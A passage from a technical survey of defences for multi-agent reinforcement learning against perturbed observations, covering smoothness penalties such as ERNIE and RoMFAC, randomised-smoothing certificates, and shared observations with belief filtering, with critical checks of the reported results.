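Bukharin and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the slope is at most *L*, perturbations of size ε change the return by at most 2*L*ε/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the altered actions over time. The other comes from altered actions leading to different states, which moves the perturbed run further from the original at every step. The bound holds for adversarial perturbations as well as noise, without conditions on the environment's dynamics.

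The bound is very loose, however. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change of 0.05 in the action probabilities gives a bound of 10, when returns can only lie between −10 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same change gives a bound of 1,000, when returns can only lie between −100 and 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would then require the action probabilities to change by no more than 0.0005. Adding the two parts of the proof exactly gives half the stated bound, which is still loose. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it gives little indication of how much return a trained team will keep.

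Bukharin and colleagues extend the theorem to teams by treating all the agents as one policy with a joint state and a joint action. The bound then uses the joint policy's slope. If each of four agents changes its action probabilities by up to 0.05, the joint probabilities can change by up to about 0.2, so the guarantee weakens as the team grows.

### Traffic lights and particles

Bukharin and colleagues' training method, ERNIE, uses a gradient attack of several steps to search for the worst perturbation, then updates the policy to reduce both the usual loss and the penalty.

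This can be unstable, because a small change in the policy may completely change the worst perturbation. ERNIE therefore treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower. The policy's gradient includes a term for how the perturbation would change with the policy's weights, whereas ordinary training holds the perturbation fixed during the update. In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes of training took 1.83 seconds with ERNIE and 1.13 seconds with plain MADDPG.

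In the main test, four agents control the traffic lights of a two-by-two grid of junctions and choose an action every second. Queues, waiting times, delays and emergency stops reduce the reward, and cars that get through a junction increase it. The table gives average rewards when ERNIE is added to COMA, an older method with a centralised critic.

| Test conditions | COMA | COMA with the penalty, ordinary training | COMA with ERNIE |
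|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −93.97 | −83.07 | −78.39 |
| Observation noise of 0.1 | −108.05 | −84.66 | −86.37 |
| Observation noise of 1.0 | −113.24 | −101.37 | −102.45 |
| Cars at 30 m/s | −108.45 | −91.69 | −91.73 |

ERNIE beat COMA in every row, including the one with accurate observations, so the defence did not reduce clean return here. ERNIE already led by 15.6 points without noise. Noise of 0.1 widened the lead to 21.7 points, but noise of 1.0 narrowed it to 10.8, because ERNIE lost 24.1 points from its clean score and COMA lost 19.3. At that level, the penalty seems to have produced a better traffic policy rather than one less sensitive to noise.

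The Stackelberg version outperformed ordinary training only when observations were accurate. Under noise, the two performed about the same, given standard deviations of 3 to 7 points. Across ten training runs of each method, the best runs were equally good with and without ERNIE, and ERNIE's improvement came from having fewer bad runs.

In the particle environments, Bukharin and colleagues added ERNIE to MADDPG and varied the observation noise in cooperative navigation, predator-prey, tag and cooperative communication. Their curves show ERNIE matching or beating MADDPG at every noise level. Although ERNIE trains agents against the worst perturbation, none of the observation tests used an adversary, so they measured only how agents cope with noise. A simpler baseline that penalised policy changes under random Gaussian perturbations also did well when the test noise was Gaussian, but it did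 badly when the cars' speed changed.

### Armies of 64

A centralised critic that receives every agent's action becomes unmanageable with dozens of agents. Mean-field methods replace the other agents' separate actions with the average action of an agent's neighbours, so the critic's input stays the same size as the population grows. *RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022) adds a smoothness penalty to one such method, the mean-field actor-critic (MFAC).

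Their penalty, the action loss, is −log π(*z* | *ŝ*, *ā*), where *z* is the agent's most likely action when its observation is accurate, *ŝ* is the perturbed state and *ā* is the neighbours' average action. The loss is 0.11 if the agent still chooses *z* with a probability of 90% after the perturbation, and 2.3 if that probability falls to 10%. A multi-step gradient attack finds the *ŝ* that makes the loss largest.

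The penalty's weight stays at zero until the policy has learned the task. It then rises steadily to a maximum three times, dropping back to zero between rises. Zhou and Liu suggest that this schedule lets agents keep finding better behaviour while they become more robust.

The experiments used two tasks in MAgent, a simulator for large populations: battle, in which 64 agents fight 64 opponents, and pursuit, in which 32 predators hunt 64 prey. The attack took ten gradient steps, with the perturbation limited to 0.075 in the maximum norm. Each figure is based on 50 rounds.

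| Agents attacked | Battles won: MFAC | Battles won: one rise | Battles won: RoMFAC | Pursuit reward: MFAC | Pursuit reward: one rise | Pursuit reward: RoMFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 52% | 100% | 3,674 | 3,282 | 3,845 |
| 16 | 24% | 54% | 86% | 2,356 | 3,233 | 3,725 |
| 32 | 0% | 46% | 88% | 1,089 | 3,172 | 3,714 |
| 64 | 0% | 26% | 90% | – | – | – |

(Zhou and Liu also list pursuit results for 48 and 64 attacked agents. With only 32 predators, these probably repeat the test with all of them attacked, and the rewards are indeed almost the same.)

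RoMFAC won 90% of its battles with every agent misled, while MFAC won none with half of its agents misled. When misled, the MFAC agents attacked empty squares and stopped advancing together.

The "one rise" columns show results for the same penalty when its weight rises only once. That version won 26% of battles with all 64 agents attacked, so the schedule matters at least as much as the penalty. It also won only 52% with accurate observations, which suggests that part of RoMFAC's advantage comes from playing better in general. Each rise adds training rounds, so RoMFAC appears to have trained for longer. Longer training can't fully explain the advantage, because Zhou and Liu also gave a rival method three rounds of increasing perturbations at a fixed weight, and it won 24% of battles with all agents attacked.

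The test attack also has the same objective as the training attack, which is to make the agent's usual action less likely. Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiment showed that an attacker can do much more harm by inducing a particular bad action, and RoMFAC's agents did not face such an attacker.

### Robots on a small grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combined this kind of penalty with adversarial training. Four agents on an eight-by-eight grid have 64 steps to reach their goals without colliding. Each sees a five-by-five window with three layers of zeros and ones, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. All four use the same network, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so a perturbation that works on one agent may work on them all.

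The first method, Adv-PPO, changes the training in four ways:

- It replaces 30% of the observations in each batch with attacked ones.
- It penalises the largest change in the action probabilities within a budget of 0.15, using Zhang and colleagues' penalty.
- It applies a second, cheaper penalty to the change caused by a random perturbation of up to 0.08.
- It keeps the version of the network that does best under attack, rather than the one with the highest clean return.

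During training, the attacker targets a frozen copy of the original policy. When Ahmed had the attacker target the current policy instead, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

The second method, Adv-PPO+MACER, continues training from the best Adv-PPO network. It adds Gaussian noise to each observation several times and penalises the policy if its usual action doesn't score far enough above the others across the noisy copies. This increases the certified radius, the perturbation size below which an action is guaranteed not to change. The guarantee applies only to a version of the policy that averages over noise at run time, but Ahmed deployed the ordinary version.

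Ahmed tested 21 settings across five kinds of perturbation: one-step gradient attacks, ten-step gradient attacks, Gaussian noise, random flips to zero or one, and missing layers. Ahmed measured success as the share of agents that reached their goals over 30 episodes per setting.

| Policy | Accurate observations | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
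| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, smoothed after training | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Both methods kept almost all of the clean success rate. The margin penalty added 2.4 points to the mean and 18 points to the worst setting, averaged over three fine-tuning runs that started from the same Adv-PPO network.

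The last row shows that a smoother policy can perform worse. Ahmed trained a new network to imitate Adv-PPO's recorded behaviour while maximising the certified radius. This network had the largest radius and the worst results. Ahmed attributes the poor results to the network reaching situations that Adv-PPO had never encountered, where it had no example to follow.

The 2.5% success rate for plain PPO should be treated with caution. Ahmed attributes it to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20, but a ten-step attack with the same budget, restarted five times from different points, left the same policy with a success rate of 72.5% and Adv-PPO+MACER with 82.5%. More steps should normally make an attack stronger. One possible reason they did not here is that both attacks only push agents away from their usual action, and the longer search may find alternatives that do less harm. Under the ten-step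 attack, Adv-PPO+MACER improved the success rate by 10 percentage points at a budget of 0.20 and 33 points at 0.30, far less than the 75 points in the table.

The gradient attacks are also unrealistic for this task. Accurate observations contain only zeros and ones, so an error of 0.30 turns a zero into at most 0.30 and a one into at least 0.70, and rounding would restore the original observation exactly. Ahmed leaves out rounding to see what training alone can do. But a real sensor that reports a wall where there is none changes a zero into a one, which rounding can't undo. The random flips and missing layers in the test are closer to this kind of error.

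### When nearly identical states need opposite actions

Suppose the blue and green robots approach a junction together and the closer one should go first. Blue should go if it is 1 cm closer than green and yield if it is 1 cm farther away. The best policy therefore changes abruptly where the distances are equal, and the penalty discourages such abrupt changes.

If the slope is limited to 0.5 per metre, switching from certainly yielding to certainly going takes at least 4 m, because the probability of yielding falls by 1 and the probability of going rises by 1, a total change of 2. At equal distances, each robot goes with probability one half. If blue's lead is equally likely to take any value between −2 m and 2 m, both robots go in one crossing out of six, even when their observations are accurate.

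The abrupt rule does better here even under attack. If an adversary can shift each robot's estimate of the lead by 0.1 m, both robots go only when the true lead is under 0.1 m, which happens in 5% of these crossings. Bukharin and colleagues argue that abrupt policies are typically not robust, so a smooth policy may do better once observations are perturbed. In this example, the smooth policy does better only when the errors reach about 0.8 m.

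Policies with continuous actions have a related problem, since the smooth compromise between stopping and going is to enter the junction at half speed. Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* describes the general difficulty, using the example of a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. A continuous mechanism can't turn a continuous input into an either-or decision within a fixed time, so it must either allow in-between decisions or have no time limit. A network that picks its top-scoring action avoids this by switching abruptly between actions, which a smoothness penalty discourages.

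The penalty does not necessarily cause crashes, though. With a budget of 0.1 m, it applies to the abrupt rule only when the lead is under 0.1 m, so a moderately weighted penalty may not remove the jump. Training could also produce a fixed convention, such as blue always yielding. This convention has a slope of zero and is safe under any false observation, but it often makes blue wait unnecessarily. It corresponds to the policies in the two-state game that ignore observations.

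Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy can come close to the best possible return, but only if rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. They name physics simulators such as MuJoCo as natural examples, but a simulator without random noise does not meet their definition. In such a simulator, two slightly different positions always lead to two different next positions, which the definition treats as completely different however close they are. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth, and suggest letting λ depend on the state.

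Researchers who want single robots to move without jitter have relaxed the penalty in other ways. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, warns that extremely smooth policies can no longer express the best behaviour, and limits the slope only locally. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) explains that this limit has to be imposed as a penalty because every region of the state space needs its own maximum slope, and there are too many regions to set them all. Kobayashi compares each state with others about as far away as the robot moves in one step. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead compares it with states that the environment could have produced from the previous one. Both methods are better suited to reducing jitter than to resisting attacks, because a slow robot's state is compared only with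 very close ones, while an adversary can change the robot's observations by the same amount at any speed.

### Choosing the weight

The three team methods set the penalty weight λ by hand. Bukharin and colleagues searched over a grid of values, Zhou and Liu raised the weight three times, and Ahmed held the main penalty at zero for the first 5% of training, then raised it to a fixed level. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) offers a more principled way to set λ, but its theory and experiments cover only single agents.

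They compare Zhang and colleagues' penalty with two others. Radial trains the policy on its usual loss, computed as if the worst perturbation had already changed its action probabilities. WocaR-RL favours actions that would still lead to a good return if the agent were attacked from then on. Andam and colleagues prove that for each method

clean return − worst-case return ≤ the method's own term + *c* × *D*,

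where *D* is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with accurate observations and with the worst false ones, and *c* is a constant. For Zhang and colleagues' penalty, the method's own term is zero. Because *D* appears in all three bounds, lowering Radial's or WocaR-RL's own term leaves part of the possible loss uncontrolled. This explains why adding Zhang and colleagues' penalty to either method helps. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it raised Radial's reward under the most damaging attacks from 543 to 3,977, and WocaR-RL's from 185 to 4,444.

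(Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' original bound, which Zhou and Liu had reused. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it rises from 19,802 to 20,000.)

Their method sets λ according to the largest loss of return the designer will accept, such as 20% of the clean return. After each round of training, the program estimates an upper bound on the loss, then raises λ if the estimate is above this limit and lowers it if the estimate is below. This makes λ a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on violating the constraint. The usual fixed λ is the special case in which that weight never changes.

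The table compares fixed and learned weights for Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Each policy was tested against 2,328 attackers, all trained against that policy with different settings. None of the three team defences has been tested this way.

| Robot | Fixed weight: clean / worst reward | Learned weight: clean / worst reward | Tolerance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 50% |
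| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 20% |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 10% |

Learning the weight greatly improved the worst case on Walker2d and helped on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper it reduced the clean reward by more than a third with no gain. Losses can also exceed the tolerance, because the program replaces parts of the bound with estimates and leaves others out. The reward fell by 53% on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, and by 33% on Walker2d with a tolerance of 10%. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, and the best value was different for each robot, although 20% gave the most consistent results across methods.

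The fixed-weight result on Walker2d also shows how much a robustness score depends on the attackers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported rewards of 2,076 and 2,468 for two versions of their method on this robot under the strongest of five attacks, with a budget of 0.05. Andam and colleagues trained their own agent with the same kind of penalty and tested it at the same budget against a much larger set of attackers, which reduced its reward to 401. Differences in training may account for part of the gap.

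## Guaranteeing that small perturbations cannot change actions

Andam and colleagues used 2,328 trained attackers, but a stronger one could still exist. Certification instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change an agent's action or push its return below a certain level. The certificates for teams use randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification that needs only a network's outputs.

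### From a vote to a radius

Randomised smoothing replaces the agent's policy with a vote, called the smoothed policy. The program makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and records the action the network picks for each. The agent then takes the most frequent action. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the shifted distribution still overlaps most of the original, so each action's share of the vote can change only slightly.

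Let *p*_A be the share of votes for the winning action and *p*_B the share for the runner-up. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the worst case, the perturbation pushes the cloud straight out of the region where the network picks the winner and into the region where it picks the runner-up. A perturbation of length *r* then lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ). The two shares are equal when *r* reaches

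*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

This is the certified radius. No perturbation with a Euclidean norm below *R* can change the smoothed policy's action.

Suppose the blue robot adds noise with σ = 0.1 m to the green robot's reported distance. If it brakes in 90% of the noisy copies and drives on in 10%, the radius is 1.28σ, or about 0.13 m. If it brakes in only 60%, the radius is 0.25σ, or about 0.025 m. An error of 0.1 m cannot change the first decision but might change the second.

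The program estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies lead to braking, the true share is at least 89.3% with 99% confidence, which reduces the radius from 1.28σ to 1.24σ. Even if all 10,000 lead to braking, the certified radius is at most about 3.3σ at that confidence. A larger σ increases this maximum but also makes the observation noisier, so the majority for one action tends to shrink.

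### Four agents, four chances of error

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) produced the first such certificates for cooperative teams. They worked with QMIX and value decomposition networks (VDN), an older method that adds up the agents' scores.

Mu and colleagues certify each agent separately and take the smallest radius as the team's, because letting the team vote on its joint action can give a much smaller radius. If each of four agents picks its top action in 90% of the copies, independently of the others, all four do so together in only 66%, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 0.40σ.

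Using separate certificates increases the chance that at least one is wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of four is wrong can reach 20% at every time step. At four per time step, an episode of 50 steps needs 200 certificates. If each had only a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, at least one would be wrong in 87% of such episodes.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with four agents and a permitted error of 5%, each agent has to pass at 1.25%. Mu and colleagues consider this too strict and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each agent, a test gives a p-value, the probability of a vote at least as one-sided as the observed one if the top action's true share were only one half. The procedure sorts the *H* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last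 one that is at most *k*α/*H*, where *k* is its place in the order and α is the permitted error. It then certifies every agent up to that place. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2 and α = 5%, it certifies three agents, while the Bonferroni correction certifies one.

Benjamini–Hochberg grants more certificates than Bonferroni but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of false certificates among those granted, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of granting any false certificate.

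With 10,000 noisy copies, the stricter guarantee would have required few extra votes. An agent passes the test at the 5% level with about 5,082 votes for its top action and at the 1.25% level with about 5,112, so the choice of correction affects only agents whose votes are almost evenly split. The Bonferroni correction also hardly changes the radius. For an agent with 9,000 votes, the radius falls from 1.25σ to 1.24σ with four tests and to 1.22σ with 200.

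### Agents that drop out of the certificate

Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by the agent's importance. To calculate importance, they take the estimated team return for the current joint action and subtract the average estimate when this agent's action is redrawn from its noisy votes. An agent whose action barely affects the team's return has an importance close to zero.

This correction changes what the test means. An agent with a p-value of 0.04 fails at a permitted error of 1%. If its importance is 0.1, the corrected value is 0.004 and it passes, although the evidence about its vote is no stronger. Because importance is measured in units of reward, multiplying every reward by ten could also change which agents pass.

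The program removes agents that fail and reports the smallest radius among the rest. If three agents have radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and the fourth fails, it reports 0.03, whereas counting the fourth would make the radius zero. In Mu and colleagues' formula, a higher importance raises the corrected p-value, so of two agents with equally uncertain votes, the program is more likely to drop the more important one. They nevertheless describe the removal as ignoring agents with little impact.

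The theorem still holds for the agents that remain, but it does not cover the fourth agent. An attacker can target that agent, and on 2s3z misleading one Stalker was enough to lose every battle. The reported radius is therefore a guarantee for the team only at steps where no agent has dropped out.

### Searching for the lowest team reward

Mu and colleagues use a tree search to bound the team's total reward when some actions lack a certificate. At each step, the search follows the top action of every agent that passes its test. For an agent that fails, it branches to try both the top action and the runner-up. The lowest total across all branches is the certified reward, which holds for perturbations up to the smallest radius found during the search. Weighting by importance makes more sense here, since an important agent needs stronger evidence before the search can ignore its runner-up.

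The tree can grow very fast. One uncertain agent at each of 20 steps gives about a million branches. If rewards are never negative, the program can abandon a branch as soon as its running total exceeds the lowest total found so far for a complete branch.

The experiments used two small games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. Both used 10,000 noisy copies and a permitted error of 1%. The table compares the certified reward with the reward under a multi-step gradient attack. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for σ = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1, in that order. A single number applies to all three values of σ.

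| Team | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.0117 / 0.0221 / 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.0144 / 0.0369 / 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 0.0147 / 0.0284 / 0.0360 | 19.4 / 14.4 / 14.0 | 19.4 / 19.4 / 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.0173 / 0.0233 / 0.0380 | −20 | −20 |

(The paper prints 0.284 for VDN in Switch at σ = 0.06. That must be a misprint, because even a unanimous vote could certify only about 0.2 there.)

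An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case reward, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two agree in 10 of the 12 settings, which would make those bounds exact. Even if exact, a guarantee of −20 for QMIX in Switch is useless, because QMIX earned −20 there with or without an attack. Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN earns more than QMIX but is less robust. The radii mostly support this, but a team that has learned little may have a large radius because it barely responds to its observations.

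The radii are small. Raising σ from 0.03 to 0.1 increased them by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, but for VDN in Switch it also reduced the certified reward from 19.4 to 14. Because the radii are measured in the Euclidean norm, they cover even smaller changes to each number when an attacker can alter all of them. For an observation of 96 numbers, like the Stalker's, a radius of 0.0384 would cover a change of 0.004 in each number. MARLSafe's gradient attack on StarCraft teams changed each number by up to 0.05.

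The search can also miss a possible action when agents have more than two. For an uncertain agent, it adds the votes for the top two actions and computes the radius from the sum. Suppose three actions receive 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes. The top two total 80%, which gives a radius of 0.84σ. Yet a perturbation of 0.5σ can raise the third action's share to 37%. If the other two shrink in proportion, to 36% and 28%, the third action wins the vote, and the tree contains no branch for it. The certified reward is then not a true lower bound. Each branch also runs the simulator only once, so in a game with random events the team could earn less than the certified reward by chance alone.

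In a single-agent test on the Atari game Freeway, Mu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than *CROP* (2021), which also searches a tree but smooths action scores instead of counting votes.

### An adversary with a budget for the whole episode

An adaptive adversary can use what it has seen so far in an episode to choose its next perturbation. Step-by-step certificates cover this adversary only when every agent's action is certified at every step and no perturbation exceeds the certified radius. In that case no action changes, so the episode unfolds as it would have without an attack.

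This argument fails at the first uncertified action. It can also fail for agents with a memory. In Mu and colleagues' model, agents act on their history, but the certificate covers only a perturbation of the current observation. A false observation that leaves the current action unchanged may stay in memory and affect a later action. An adversary can also exceed the certified radius by concentrating its perturbation on one decisive step, even if its total perturbation over the episode is small.

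*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) bounds a single agent's reward over a whole episode rather than guaranteeing its individual actions. The agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result without taking a vote, so smoothing adds almost no computation at run time. The adversary has a total budget *B*, which limits the square root of the summed squares of all its perturbations, and can use it at any time during the episode.

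The proof for a single decision does not carry over directly to a sequence of decisions. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise it drew, and the adversary can use that information to choose its second perturbation. The joint distribution of the perturbed observations is then no longer a Gaussian shifted by a fixed amount.

Kumar and colleagues get round this in two steps. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing at random. They then show that the worst case over all environments and policies is no worse than one in which the adversary spends its whole budget on the first number of the first observation. That leaves two Gaussian clouds a distance *B* apart. If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability *p* when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with a probability of at least

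Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ).

For *p* = 90%, this guarantees 78% when *B* is half of σ, 61% when *B* equals σ, and 24% when *B* is twice σ. Repeating the calculation for every possible reward threshold gives a bound on the expected reward. The guarantee allows individual actions to change, which matters in a game like Pong, where most moves have no effect while the ball is far away.

On Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher reward than undefended agents earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The budget an attacker needs to disrupt every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent's tolerance for noise does not.

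Kumar and colleagues leave teams to future work, but their proof should also cover a team whose observations are joined into one, because it treats the agent and its environment as one unknown system. This would give a single certificate for the team's reward, without multiple tests or dropped agents. But the agents would share one perturbation budget. If an adversary shifts the observations of four agents by 0.03 each at each of 100 steps, the total perturbation is 0.03 × √400 = 0.6. With σ = 0.1, a team with a 90% chance of success without an attack would be guaranteed only about a one-in-a-million chance under this one.

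Later researchers extended the whole-episode bound, again for single agents. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) computes it by solving an optimisation problem over all reward distributions close enough to the one without an attack. This gives tighter bounds for the Euclidean norm and covers a budget on the sum of absolute changes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) adapts the method for designers who want to avoid bad outcomes as well as earn a good average. Agents trained to be somewhat risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds, but too much aversion made them so cautious that the bounds fell again. The calculation assumes the adversary perturbs only the first observation, which Kumar and colleagues had derived as a worst case for the Euclidean norm.

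### Larger radii and what they cost

Kumar and colleagues train agents on noisy observations to cope with noise at run time, but that training does not aim for a large radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty when the score of the agent's top action is too close to the runner-up's. (Ahmed's margin penalty for path-finding robots is similar.) Adding the penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning inflated the scores and destabilised training. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the usual way, and the main network learns to imitate its choices while widening the gap between the top two scores.

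Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on Cartpole, a driving task and three Atari games, using Kumar and colleagues' certificate throughout. CAMP's largest gain was on Cartpole with five frames of observation, where it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, and its gains on Atari were smaller. In most tasks, CAMP took about twice as long to train as training with plain noise. On Freeway, for example, it took 29.8 GPU hours, compared with 14.6 for plain noise.

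Some decisions remained fragile under CAMP. In every configuration, the smallest gap between an agent's top two scores over 10,000 games of Cartpole was at most 0.0002. Such an agent can have a good certificate for the whole episode but almost none for its least certain action. CAMP was tested only on single agents, so it is unknown whether it would enlarge the radii of a QMIX team.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. At the speeds they report for one graphics card, this takes about half an hour for Cartpole, nearly four hours for Freeway and up to 13 hours for full games of Pong. Mu and colleagues' team certificates require 10,000 noisy copies of the observations at every step of every branch. With four agents and 50 steps, one branch requires two million network evaluations.

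The reward lost when observations are accurate can be a bigger obstacle. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that earlier smoothed PPO agents earned less with accurate observations and only slightly more under attack. Its method trains agents for smoothing and raises both their rewards and their guaranteed bounds.

The most recent figures for teams come from Ahmed's four path-finding robots. With accurate observations, smoothing any of the policies with σ = 0.1 reduced the success rate to about 65%, while the best unsmoothed policies reached 95% or more. Because of this loss, Ahmed deployed the unsmoothed policies and used the radius only to compare how smooth they were.

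The certificate would not have covered a realistic fault anyway. One false wall changes a zero to a one, which is a perturbation of size 1, but the best policy's average certified radius was 0.141. With Ahmed's 500 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 2.2σ, so covering one false wall would require σ to be at least 0.45. Noise that strong would push about 13% of the cells past the halfway point between zero and one.

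## Sharing and remembering observations when agents see badly

One false wall is too large a perturbation for Ahmed's certificates, but a teammate that can see the same cell could report that it is empty, or the robot might remember driving through it. A third kind of remedy uses such extra information to work out the true state, instead of making the policy tolerate a false one. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (Kilinc and Montana, 2018) studies an extreme case in which most agents receive almost useless observations and the team has to learn whose observation to share.

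### Learning whose observation to share

Their six tasks are versions of cooperative navigation with three agents and three landmarks. In three of the tasks, one agent sees the landmarks correctly and the other two see them in the wrong places. The agent that sees correctly stays the same in one task, changes between episodes in another, and changes within an episode in the third, where it is whichever agent is closest to the centre. In the other three tasks, each agent has its own landmark to reach but sees only one of the three correctly, which may be a teammate's. Depending on the task, the landmark each agent sees correctly stays the same, changes between episodes, or changes within an episode.

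Nobody tells the agents which observations are correct. In Kilinc and Montana's method, MADDPG-M, each agent has a communication policy that turns its own observation into a number between 0 and 1. The observation with the highest number goes to the whole team. When agents need different landmarks, each agent outputs a separate number for every recipient. Each agent also has a second policy, which chooses its movement based on its own observation and the one it received.

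Learning the movement and communication policies at once is hard because an agent that heads for a false landmark earns a reward unrelated to what it sees. Kilinc and Montana therefore reward the two policies differently during training. The movement policy gets more reward the closer the agent comes to the landmarks in the shared observation, even if they are false, so it learns to go to the positions it is given. The communication policy gets the task's real reward, summed over five steps during which the shared observation stays fixed, so it learns which observations lead agents to the true landmarks. This works because a program can measure the distance to any claimed position, a measure with no obvious equivalent in StarCraft.

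The table shows average rewards over five repetitions of 1,000 test episodes. The last column is the share of steps in which every agent received the correct observation.

| Task | No sharing (MADDPG) | Everyone's observations pooled | Learned sharing | Correct sharing built in | Learned choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sighted agent, fixed | −54.00 | −39.95 | −39.73 | −39.26 | 99.98% |
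| One sighted agent, changes between episodes | −58.67 | −51.42 | −43.34 | −43.44 | 99.54% |
| One sighted agent, changes within episodes | −63.44 | −60.98 | −43.91 | −41.25 | 88.82% |
| Own landmarks, fixed | −79.47 | −45.09 | −48.16 | −51.57 | 96.89% |
| Own landmarks, changes between episodes | −76.60 | −52.73 | −50.55 | −54.34 | 47.43% |
| Own landmarks, changes within episodes | −70.15 | −61.39 | −57.53 | −53.20 | 28.98% |

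Pooling gives every agent all three observations. It worked as well as learned sharing when the sighted agent never changed, but when the sighted agent changed within an episode, it did no better than training the agents separately with no sharing (−60.66). The pooled observations contain everything the agents need, including the positions that show who is closest to the centre, but the agents failed to learn how to use this information.

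The case for selective sharing is weaker when agents have their own landmarks. Pooling did best when the pattern was fixed, but the differences between the three kinds of sharing are smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 7 to 12 points. When the pattern changed between episodes, the learned choices were right less than half the time, yet for reasons that are unclear, the team scored slightly higher than it did with correct sharing built in.

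The agents can learn whom to trust only because they have a reliable clue. When the sighted agent changes between episodes, a flag in its observation identifies it. When the sighted agent changes within an episode, agents can work out who is closest to the centre because they always see each other's relative positions correctly. An adversary who falsified the flag could cause the whole team to receive the wrong landmarks.

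### What memory can and cannot remove

An agent without teammates to ask can still combine its current observation with earlier ones. If *n* readings of a fixed position have independent errors with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. (The sum of the errors has variance *n*σ², and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*.) With σ = 0.2 m, the typical error falls to 0.1 m after 4 readings, 0.05 m after 16 and 0.02 m after 100.

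If an adversary also adds 0.1 m to every reading, then after 100 readings the random part of the error has shrunk to 0.02 m, but the 0.1 m offset remains. The readings agree with each other, so the agent has good reason to be confident in a wrong position.

Simple averaging also fails when things move. If the green robot drives at 1 m/s and the blue one averages four readings taken 0.1 s apart, the average is 0.15 m behind green's current position. The standard solution is to keep a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far, and to update it in two stages. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026), which adds filters of this kind to multi-agent policies after training, writes the stages as

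predict: *b̄*(*s*′) = Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

update: *b*(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′) *b̄*(*s*′).

The first line uses the physics and the last action *a* to move the old belief *b* forward. The second gives more weight to states that would make the new observation *o* likely. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation for continuous states with many dimensions. But if the physics are linear and all errors are Gaussian, a mean and a covariance fully describe the belief, and the two lines become the Kalman filter.

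Suppose blue predicts that green is 3.00 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and then gets a reading of 3.20 m from a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The filter gives the reading a weight of 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 3.04 m, with a standard deviation of 0.09 m.

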